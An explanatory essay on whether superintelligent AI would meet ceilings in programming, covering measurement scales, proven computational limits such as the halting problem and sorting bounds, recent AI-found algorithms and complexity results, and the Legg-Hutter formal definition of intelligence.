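# Will Artificial Superintelligence Hit Limits on Tasks Such as Programming, and How Soon?

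## What counts as a limit on an AI's ability

Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether its abilities would keep growing or level off. Programming is a useful test case because computers can check much of a programmer's work, and mathematicians have proved some limits on what any program can do. AI systems are also software, so a limit on programming would restrict how far AI can improve its successors.

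### Superintelligence and programming

In *From AGI to ASI*, a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) compare superintelligence with whole organisations of people. They define human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by contrast, would reliably outperform, for example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would take a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited access to later tools could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem, and then no system could ever pass the test.

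AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, does not meet this definition because its skill covers one domain. An AI that surpassed everyone only at programming would not be a superintelligence either, and it could arrive earlier. The definition sets a minimum level of ability relative to people, so how far ability can rise above that level is a separate question.

A programmer finds an algorithm (a step-by-step method for solving a problem), writes code that carries it out correctly, makes the code fast, fits many pieces of code into a large system, and decides what to build. In *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) grade this work by the scope of the change, the difficulty of the reasoning, and how much a person still takes part. A task may be small but difficult, like cracking a cipher with one short program,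 or large but easy, like tidying up thousands of files in an old codebase. Some tasks are both large and difficult. For example, engineers made V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, about twenty times faster by reworking several of its layers together. In 2025 Gu and colleagues still counted reliable work in large codebases as a challenge for AI. Genewein and colleagues cite the example of Bun, a 500,000-line program. By 2026 an AI had ported it from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

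The computer scientist Fred Brooks argued in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing it, and that writing the design as code is comparatively easy. If Brooks was right, an AI that wrote flawless code could still have room to improve at most of programming.

The activities can also stop improving at different points. Correctness has an obvious maximum, because code either meets a complete specification or doesn't. Running time can fall only so far. The size of a system has no apparent maximum, and there is no agreed scale for judgement about what to build, so nobody can say where its maximum would be.

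### Ceilings and diminishing returns

A ceiling is a level of performance that no amount of further effort can exceed. Returns diminish when each further unit of effort or computing power brings a smaller gain than the last. This can happen with or without a ceiling. Suppose one AI's score rises by 1 point in the first year, 1/2 in the next, then 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Its total never passes 2. Suppose another AI gains 1 point, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Its gains also shrink towards zero, but its total eventually passes any given number. After three years the scores are 1.75 and 1.83, a difference too small for most tests to detect. The second AI would need 12,367 years to pass 10 points, so progress can be too slow to be useful even without a ceiling.

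The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related point about economic models of AI progress in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He explains that the standard models include diminishing returns that can slow growth but never stop it. He regards this as a by-product of the simple formula economists chose, since slightly more flexible formulas level off easily. The models therefore cannot be used to determine whether a ceiling exists.

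Ord also lists the levels at which an AI's ability might stop rising. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts, could lose a game whose rules favour the opponent, and would fail to predict some chaotic systems. The limit of intelligence for a given stock of resources may be somewhat lower. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.

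The remaining ceilings on Ord's list hold only for a particular way of building AI, and a change of hardware, method or data could lift them:

- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Method.** The best possible neural network, the type of program behind today's leading AI models, may make far from the best use of its computing power.
- **Data.** Training data leave out much that people never put into words, so a very intelligent system could still lack particular skills.
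- **Starting point.** An AI that improves itself might stall before any of these limits because of some weakness in the system it began from.

A plateau in today's models is evidence about these conditional ceilings but only weak evidence about the absolute ones. Likewise, a proof that no reasoner can solve a certain problem is no reason to think that current methods will come close to that ceiling.

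A limit on AI's ability does not have to be near human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to be catastrophic, but they grant that intelligence is not a single quantity and that AI may meet bottlenecks and plateaus. They do so in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reply that human intelligence has many limitations too, and people still far outdo chimpanzees. This comparison shows that two limited minds can differ greatly in ability, but it doesn't provide an estimate of where AI's limits are.

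### How the choice of scale can create or hide a limit

Computer chess has one of the longest records of machine progress, and whether that progress looks linear or exponential depends on the units. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, where only the difference between two ratings has meaning. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, with a draw counted as half a win. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates AI models by pitting their designs against each other, uses the same formula. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) traced chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 Elo points a year. That is linear growth in Elo, but every 120 points doubles the odds, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent grew exponentially, by about 24% a year, doubling roughly every three years.

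The returns to computing power also look different when Elo points are converted into odds. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and they stress that the input must grow exponentially for the output to grow linearly. In terms of odds, 242 points is a fourfold improvement. Ten times the input for four times the output still means diminishing returns, but much milder ones. Ord doubts that there is always a fact of the matter about which description is the natural one.

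On a percentage scale, the same progress seems to level off. In 2021 the program Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3547, 665 points above the human record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. By the formula, that gap gives odds of about 46 to 1 and an expected score of 97.9%. Another 400 points would raise the odds to 460 to 1 but the score to only 99.8%. Further progress no longer matters to anyone who just wants to beat people at chess. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. Chess may also have a real ceiling, since the game is finite and a perfect way to play it exists, but the percentage would flatten even without one.

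A percentage is a bounded measure, meaning a score with a fixed maximum. Ord compares scales by asking whether unlimited growth on one implies unlimited growth on the other. Elo and odds pass this test because Elo is a logarithm of the odds. Switching between them can turn a curve into a straight line but cannot add or remove a ceiling. A percentage fails because even unlimited growth in Elo or odds can only bring it closer to 100.

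Reliability provides an example in the opposite direction, where a harmless event on a bounded scale looks like an explosion on an unbounded one. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. Take an AI that completes one programming task an hour and has the same chance of success each time:

| Success rate | Failures in 10,000 tasks | Mean time between failures | Chance of 100 successes in a row |
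|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 100 hours (about 4 days) | 37% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 hours (about 6 weeks) | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | 100% |

Raising an AI's reliability from 99.9% to 100% is a gain of only a tenth of a percentage point, but it increases the mean time between failures from six weeks to infinity. The AI has only stopped making mistakes on one sort of task, and it may still be slow, expensive or unable to do anything harder. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way something is measured. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact. The time horizon, a popular measure of the length of task that an AI can complete, could go to infinity in much the same way.

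It is disputed whether a real system can have a success rate of exactly 100%. Ord sees nothing paradoxical in it. A forum post, *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, argues that if an unrecoverable error has any chance of occurring, a long enough task will contain one. Testing cannot settle the question, because even 1,000 successes in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of 0.3%, or about one failure in 330 tasks.

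The right scale depends on what people want from the system. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI coding agents. The first checks the agent's code at regular intervals and wants each batch to be right, while the second wants to hand over longer and longer jobs at a tolerable rate of error. Suppose a job consists of independent steps that must all succeed, and a new model raises the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%. If each batch is a single step, the first engineer's success rate rises by 0.9 percentage points, and later models can add at most another 0.1. For the second engineer, the longest job that the agent finishes half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 693, and another tenfold cut in the error rate would multiply it by about ten again.

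The same paper also proves that if all developers share in the progress of hardware and software, one with a fixed budget will eventually catch up, on any bounded measure, with one whose spending grows exponentially, because both scores converge on the same value. A shrinking gap between the best AI models and the cheap ones can therefore result from using a bounded measure, just as a flattening curve can.

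### Effective compute and orders of magnitude

Researchers often measure the distance to a limit in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the calculations, effective compute triples without any new hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate from the trends of the past decade that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and software efficiency 3-fold. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10, so it has been growing by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year. Another ten years at that pace would multiply it by ten billion.

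That estimate is uncertain, since Genewein and colleagues also cite work that puts the yearly gain in software efficiency at about 6-fold, which would double the total. A single multiplier is also a simplification. According to research that Fogelson and colleagues discuss, many of the savings grow with the size of the training run, so a large developer gains more from the same invention than a small one.

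Effective compute is also a measure of what goes into an AI, and ability may not grow at the same rate. Ord warns that even unlimited effective compute might leave gaps in ability. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code that must pass tests. Performance may plateau on tasks without such a check. Programming involves both kinds of task. A computer can test whether code gives the right output and how long it takes to run, but it has no comparable test for whether the program was worth writing.

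For each part of programming, we need to ask whether a ceiling exists and, if so, how far above present systems it is and how fast AI is approaching it.

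## Limits that mathematics sets on every programmer

Some limits on programming follow from proofs that make no assumption about who or what writes the code, so they apply even to a superintelligence, and no new chip or training method will remove them. But there are fewer such limits than people often suppose. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems disproved several supposed limits that computer scientists had taken for granted.

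### Questions that no program can always answer

The best-known proof of this kind goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. It concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. No program can solve this problem in every case, and the proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose someone has written a program called Halts. It reads the code of any program, together with an input, and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".
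2. Use it to write another program, Contrary, which reads the code of a program P and runs Halts to find out what P would do with its own code as input. If the output is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the output is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
3. Run Contrary on its own code. If Halts outputs "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if Halts outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. Halts is wrong either way, so a program that is always right cannot exist.

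The argument holds however Halts works. An AI is also a program, so Halts could be a superintelligence, and Contrary would then contain a copy of it.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to other properties of programs. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for all programs, whether their behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. This rules out a perfect bug-finder. For any program P and input x, one can write a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts a list by a method known to be correct. The new program sorts correctly exactly when P stops on x, so a bug-finder that could tell whether any given program sorts correctly would solve the halting problem. A perfect detector of security holes is impossible for nearly the same reason. A program that runs P on x and then publishes a password is safe exactly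 when P runs forever on x, so the detector would also solve the halting problem.

Perfect code optimisation is impossible too. Suppose an optimiser could turn every program into the shortest one that behaves identically. Given a program that runs another program P on input x and prints nothing, it would return an empty program if P stops and a one-line endless loop if P never stops. Its output would therefore show whether P stops on x, which would solve the halting problem.

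Every optimiser leaves some program longer than it has to be, and someone can always add a rule for that program to produce a better optimiser. Compiler writers, whose programs translate code into machine instructions, jokingly call this their full employment theorem. Undecidability therefore rules out a perfect optimiser, but it does not cause a plateau, because there is always something left to improve.

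### Why undecidability rarely stops a programmer

The proofs rule out a method that is right about every program, but they allow one that sometimes outputs "don't know", or one that is right about all the programs anybody wants. Programmers also choose what they write, so someone who needs a sorting program can write one whose loops obviously end, and never has to judge an arbitrary piece of code. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, meets its specification. They could do this despite Rice's theorem because they had designed the kernel with the proof in mind.

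Enough work can also settle individual hard cases. A short program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. Until November 2026 nobody knew whether such a program would stop. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the AI company Anthropic then released a proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis, which means the program would run forever.

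The incompleteness theorems of Kurt Gödel and his successors show that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, including statements that a certain program never stops. New axioms can settle some of these statements, but the larger system leaves others undecided. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) applies these theorems to AI systems and also proves that as a system expands, its gains in the share of tasks solved must shrink to zero. The proof assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed and that the system never loses an ability. Any bounded measure that never falls must level off in this way, even for an AI that ends up solving every task.

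### Lower bounds, and a task that people have already perfected

A lower bound is a proof that no program can solve a problem in fewer than a stated number of steps. For sorting by comparisons, the proof needs only counting. Ten items can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and a sorting program must distinguish them all because each requires a different rearrangement. One comparison ("is this item larger than that one?") has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. 2^21 is 2,097,152, which is too few, and 2^22 is 4,194,304. Sorting ten items therefore takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, and sorting n items takes at least log2(n!).

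In 1959, Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published a method that sorts ten items with at most 22 comparisons, and not even a superintelligence could find one that guarantees fewer. For twelve items the counting argument gives 29, but an exhaustive computer search by Mark Wells in 1965 showed that the minimum is 30, which the Ford-Johnson method achieves. For a million items the bound is about 18.49 million comparisons, and merge sort, a textbook method from 1945, never needs more than 18.95 million, about 2.5% above the bound.

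A limit on one way of doing a task may leave plenty of room for improvement in another. The sorting bound, for example, covers only comparisons. Radix sort, which deals whole numbers into piles digit by digit, makes no comparisons and can be faster. Sorting routines can also improve without making fewer comparisons. In 2023 Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI system called AlphaDev to search for short sorting routines in machine code, and it found a routine for three items that was one instruction shorter than the best that people had written.

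### Problems with no fastest program

Unlike sorting by comparisons, some problems have no best method. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for any chosen speed-up, such as from 2^t steps to t steps, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all sufficiently large inputs. The same is true of the faster program, so the improvements never end.

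Blum constructed such problems from a numbered list of all possible programs. As the inputs grow, the construction tests programs from the list, and whenever one finishes too quickly, it defines the correct answer as something other than that program's output, so fast programs get at least one answer wrong. Anyone computing the correct answers has to repeat these tests, and the programs near the top of the list take longest to test. But the construction rules out each program at most once, so a programmer could store the outcomes for the first thousand programs in a table and skip those tests. A table for the first million would save more time, and a larger table could always save even more.

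Even a superintelligence would never run out of possible improvements on such a problem. However, no general method can produce the tables, because nobody can always tell whether a program that has escaped so far will be caught later. Each speed-up may also begin only at inputs larger than anyone will ever have. Blum's problems are also artificial, built to prove the point.

In 1973, Leonid Levin described universal search, a program that no other program can beat by more than a constant factor on problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. It runs all possible programs side by side, halving a program's share of computing time for every extra bit of length, checks each output, and stops at the first correct one. If the best program for the task is L bits long and takes t steps, universal search takes roughly 2^L times t steps, plus the checking. The factor 2^L does not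 grow with the input, so the limit applies even to programs written by a superintelligence. But for a program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, that factor is about 10^301.

In 2002, Marcus Hutter cut the main factor to 5 for any precisely defined problem. His algorithm searches through all possible proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time, and meanwhile runs the fastest program it has found a proof for. In exchange, the proof search adds a fixed time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. This doesn't contradict Blum, because Hutter's guarantee covers only programs whose correctness and speed can be proved, and Blum's endless series of faster programs extends beyond those.

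By theorists' usual standard, which ignores constant factors, an optimal programmer has existed since 1973, but nobody can use it because it would have to run some 2^1000 bad programs before finding a good one. An intelligent programmer can find a good program without running so many bad ones first. A superintelligence's advantage could therefore lie in the constant factors that theorists leave out.

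### Limits that were only assumptions

For most problems of practical interest, nobody has proved a lower bound much above the time it takes to read the input, so computer scientists rely on hypotheses instead. In the 3SUM problem, a program must decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A method that students learn takes about n^2 steps, and decades of research had improved on it only slightly. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, a program must find the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the classic methods take about n^3 steps. Researchers came to assume that no program could lower either exponent, and they used this assumption to derive the supposed difficulty of many other problems.

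Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows how to solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in about n^2.9995. The algorithm came from an internal research model at Anthropic. An employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on the difficulty of a related problem, and it instead found a faster way to solve that problem. The session produced 16 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input. In September 2026 Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar ideas without success, and they simplified, strengthened and extended it. An Anthropic model then verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

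Much of the groundwork was decades old. Earlier researchers had shown that anyone who could quickly find certain triangles in a network could also solve 3SUM and shortest paths quickly. They took this as evidence that finding the triangles was hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams instead find the triangles quickly and use the connection to solve the other two problems faster. To find the triangles, they calculate a few chosen entries in the product of a tall, narrow matrix (a table of numbers) and a short, wide one. The new algorithm uses a fast multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips every calculation that contributes only to unwanted entries. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gives a version in which each wanted entry is the sum of six shared products minus one product used only for that entry.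 The shared products save work because each is used for many entries.

The gain is tiny at any realistic size. The new running time is smaller than n^2 by a factor of n^0.0008. For a billion numbers that factor is 1.017, a saving of 1.6%. For 10^80 numbers, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, the saving would be 14%, and halving the running time would take about 10^376 numbers. These figures ignore constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". Older improvements that left the exponent at 2 give much larger gains at realistic sizes. Ilya Baran, Erik Demaine and Mihai Pătraşcu published one in 2008 that divides n^2 by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of n, but for a billion numbers this factor is about 37, again ignoring constants.

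The result matters more for removing a supposed limit than for the speedup. Earlier proofs that 3SUM requires n^2 steps covered only programs that learn about the numbers by testing weighted sums of three of them at a time, and the new algorithm works differently. For programs in general, the proved minimum is little more than reading each number once, so with a billion numbers, the fastest possible program could need anywhere from about 10^9 to almost 10^18 steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect lower exponents and point out that one algorithm has sped up a whole family of problems. For other problems, such as deciding whether three out of n points in a plane lie on a line, the evidence that they were hard is gone, but there is still no faster algorithm.

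### P versus NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The most famous unproved limit concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check. The class P contains the problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Much of programming has this form, such as finding a program shorter than 1,000 characters that passes a given set of tests within a million steps. Checking a candidate is quick, but finding one that passes may mean searching through an astronomical number of them. If P equalled NP, all such searches could be done in polynomial time. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ, but as of November 2026 no one had proved it.

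Turing's style of argument cannot settle whether P equals NP. His proof would still work if programs could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers some fixed question in a single step. But one known oracle makes P equal to NP and another makes them differ, according to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), so an argument that works with every oracle cannot prove either answer.

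The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 made a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that all the three-part conditions in a list hold. Trying all possibilities takes about 2^n steps. Cleverer methods reduce this, to 1.3^n for instance, but the hypothesis was that no method can avoid exponential growth of this kind. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that one of the company's models had refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with an algorithm that a Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. In the title, o(n) means an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

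The exponent grows only a little more slowly, though. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give it as roughly n log log n / √(log n), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. This leaves standing an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is that no program solves such problems in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power below 1 in the exponent. Brunner and colleagues show that many conclusions drawn from the refuted hypothesis also follow from the older one, with slightly smaller exponents. They also list still weaker assumptions to use if that one fails.

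*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends the speed-up from 3-SAT to every nondeterministic Turing machine, an imaginary computer that always guesses right. An ordinary computer can simulate t steps of such a machine in a time that grows more slowly than any exponential in t. The new method may not speed up some other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses several in which the solution must form a connected network. The obvious way to translate that requirement into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the speed-up disappears.

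Nobody will run either algorithm. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method tries all possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions of a 3-SAT problem). Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, worked out the input size at which Anthropic's method overtakes the best older ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, he lowered it from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, it remains around 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so a usable method would have to rest on a different idea.

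### Matrix multiplication, where AI found both the method and the limit

Most of the computation in training a neural network is matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method uses n^3 multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that two 2-by-2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method recursively to blocks of larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

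AI systems have since improved on this. AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version with automatic tests, and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. Applied at every level, the new method multiplies two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices with about 10% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's. AlphaEvolve also made a less mathematical discovery that was of more immediate use, a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces for Google's chips. This made the operation 23% faster and shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Genewein and colleagues imagine that almost anyone could run such searches for a few dollars if the cost of a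 fixed AI workload fell at least fourfold a year for ten years.

By 2026 theorists had lowered the upper bound on the exponent to just under 2.372, and many were confident that the true value was 2. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI published a proof in October that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, and another on 24 November that it cannot be lower. He had expected a lower bound above 2 to be about as hard to prove as P ≠ NP. The second proof means that no programmer, however intelligent, will find a method with an exponent below 2.25.

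The running time can still fall. The exponent describes growth on very large matrices and ignores constants, which are too large for practical use in the methods with the lowest exponents. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1982 that no single formula of Strassen's type reaches the best possible exponent. Every such formula can therefore be improved on, which is a mild version of Blum's endless improvement.

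AI has also proved a limit related to P versus NP. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP, which Aaronson describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proofs show that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix using only additions and multiplications requires more than polynomially many operations. This proved minimum is far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method uses, and the proofs leave P versus NP open.

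The gap between theory and practice is widest in a result about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is among the most widely used algorithms in engineering. The standard method takes about n log n steps for a signal of n samples. OpenAI's release of 372 papers in October 2026 included an algorithm that lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the release's results, but has no doubt that people who understood the ideas behind them could put some to practical use.

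### Why the hardest inputs say little about the usual ones

Most of these limits concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, then every fast program for 3-SAT fails on some inputs, but those inputs could be ones that never come up in practice. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve SAT problems with more than a million variables, although 2^1,000,000 possibilities are far too many to try. Solvers can exploit the structure of these problems, such as when one choice forces thousands of others. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest tour through 85,900 points from a chip-making application and proved that no shorter one exists.

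Inputs that make an algorithm slow can be rare, as they are for the simplex method, which companies use to plan production and transport. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it takes exponentially many steps, but in practice it is fast. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why in 2001. They showed that adding a little random noise to the numbers in any such problem makes the expected number of steps polynomial for a version of the method, so the slow cases depend on exact numbers. Many users also don't need the perfect answer. A delivery firm loses little with a route 1% longer than the shortest, and an AI that writes its planning software could fully meet its needs without coming near a worst-case limit.

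Cryptographers need problems that are hard on nearly all inputs, because a code is worthless if an attacker can break most of its keys. A proof that P differs from NP would guarantee only that some hard inputs exist. Anthropic's model found the 3SUM algorithm while examining constructions that relied on a problem people believed to be hard on typical inputs. The model first found a faster method for typical inputs, then extended it to all inputs.

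## Whether intelligence has an upper bound

Proofs about sorting or matrix multiplication each establish a limit for only one task. Asking whether intelligence as a whole has a limit requires a definition of intelligence. The best-known formal definition has a built-in maximum score, but we can infer little from that maximum about how good an AI can become at programming.

### A definition with a maximum score

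Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Chess is an environment that pays for winning, and a programming job could be one that pays for every test the code passes. The agent's score is a sum over environments:

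Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
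- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about a millionth.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers but gives 58 next, which nobody would call the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

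Every agent scores less than 1, because no reward total exceeds 1, the weights add up to at most 1, and some environments give no reward for any action.

A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, giving simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it updates the weights by the rules of probability. It then works through every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

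AIXI does best on average, but a less intelligent agent can do better in some cases. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player answers "yes". By the 13th note, any intelligent player has learned to answer "yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who had not noticed the pattern might answer "no" and survive.

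### Whether every AI can be bettered

Every program falls short of the maximum set by AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. This does not by itself show that there is always room for a better AI.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider agents that live forever and value later rewards less than earlier ones. They prove that programs can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score, which AIXI achieves, but can never reach it. For any program, there is therefore always a better one.

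The improvements may be worthless, however. The proof uses a program that simply looks up AIXI's first k actions in a table and does anything at all afterwards. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, everything after the first 1,000 steps makes up only 0.004% of the total value. A table for 1,000 steps would thus bring a program within 0.00004 points of the maximum. Better programs would still exist without end, but all their gains together could not exceed 0.00004. (Nobody could build the table. With only two possible responses at each step it would need about 10^301 rows, and no general method can fill them in.)

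Intelligence has an upper bound for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, point out that such an agent can behave in only finitely many ways, so one of them is best, and a finite program can carry it out. There may be no practical way to find that program.

In practice, the distance to AIXI matters less than the resources needed to reduce it. Some programs approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. But Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, note that the brute-force versions need resources to grow very rapidly for intelligence to grow linearly.

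### Why the ranking depends on the reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the programming language used to describe it. If machine A can run machine B's programs through a 50-bit interpreter, an environment's complexity on A is at most 50 bits greater than on B. Those 50 bits can change the environment's weight in the Legg-Hutter formula by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15, although theorists often treat such a constant as negligible.

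Leike and Hutter show how much an agent's intelligence score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They take an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and the other brings none, then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. With similar constructions, they prove that any program, even one that does nothing, comes close to the top score on some reference machine, and that an AIXI built for one machine can come close to the bottom score on another.

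Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines and expected the choice among those to matter little for highly intelligent agents, which is reasonable, but they did not prove it. No one has found a natural choice of machine either. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, and found that none exists. Requiring the machine to have a short interpreter on some standard machine would still leave someone to choose the standard machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) narrows the search slightly by showing that any suitable class of machines would have to exclude arbitrary weightings.

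A newer reply, *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), accepts that the ranking depends on the reference machine and uses a language model as that machine, because it reflects what people know and care about. A pattern counts as simple if a few ordinary words can describe it to the model. The sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" is then an easy item, because "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" generates it.

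The objection concerns rankings. It gives no reason to doubt that the measure has a maximum, because scores stay below 1 on every reference machine.

An objection that matters more for programming is that, because the weights have a finite total, all environments beyond some level of complexity must together add almost nothing to the Legg-Hutter score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) puts that level at about 100 bits, and almost all environments are more complex than that. A software project whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits has a weight of roughly 10^−301. An AI could go from failing at all such projects to completing them perfectly, and its score would barely change.

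### Why gains must shrink on a fixed set of tasks

The same flattening occurs on every bounded measure. Majumdar proves that gains on a fixed set of tasks must shrink if no ability is ever lost, because all future gains together cannot exceed the share of tasks still unsolved. Once an AI solves 60% of the tasks, at most 40 later versions can each add a full percentage point.

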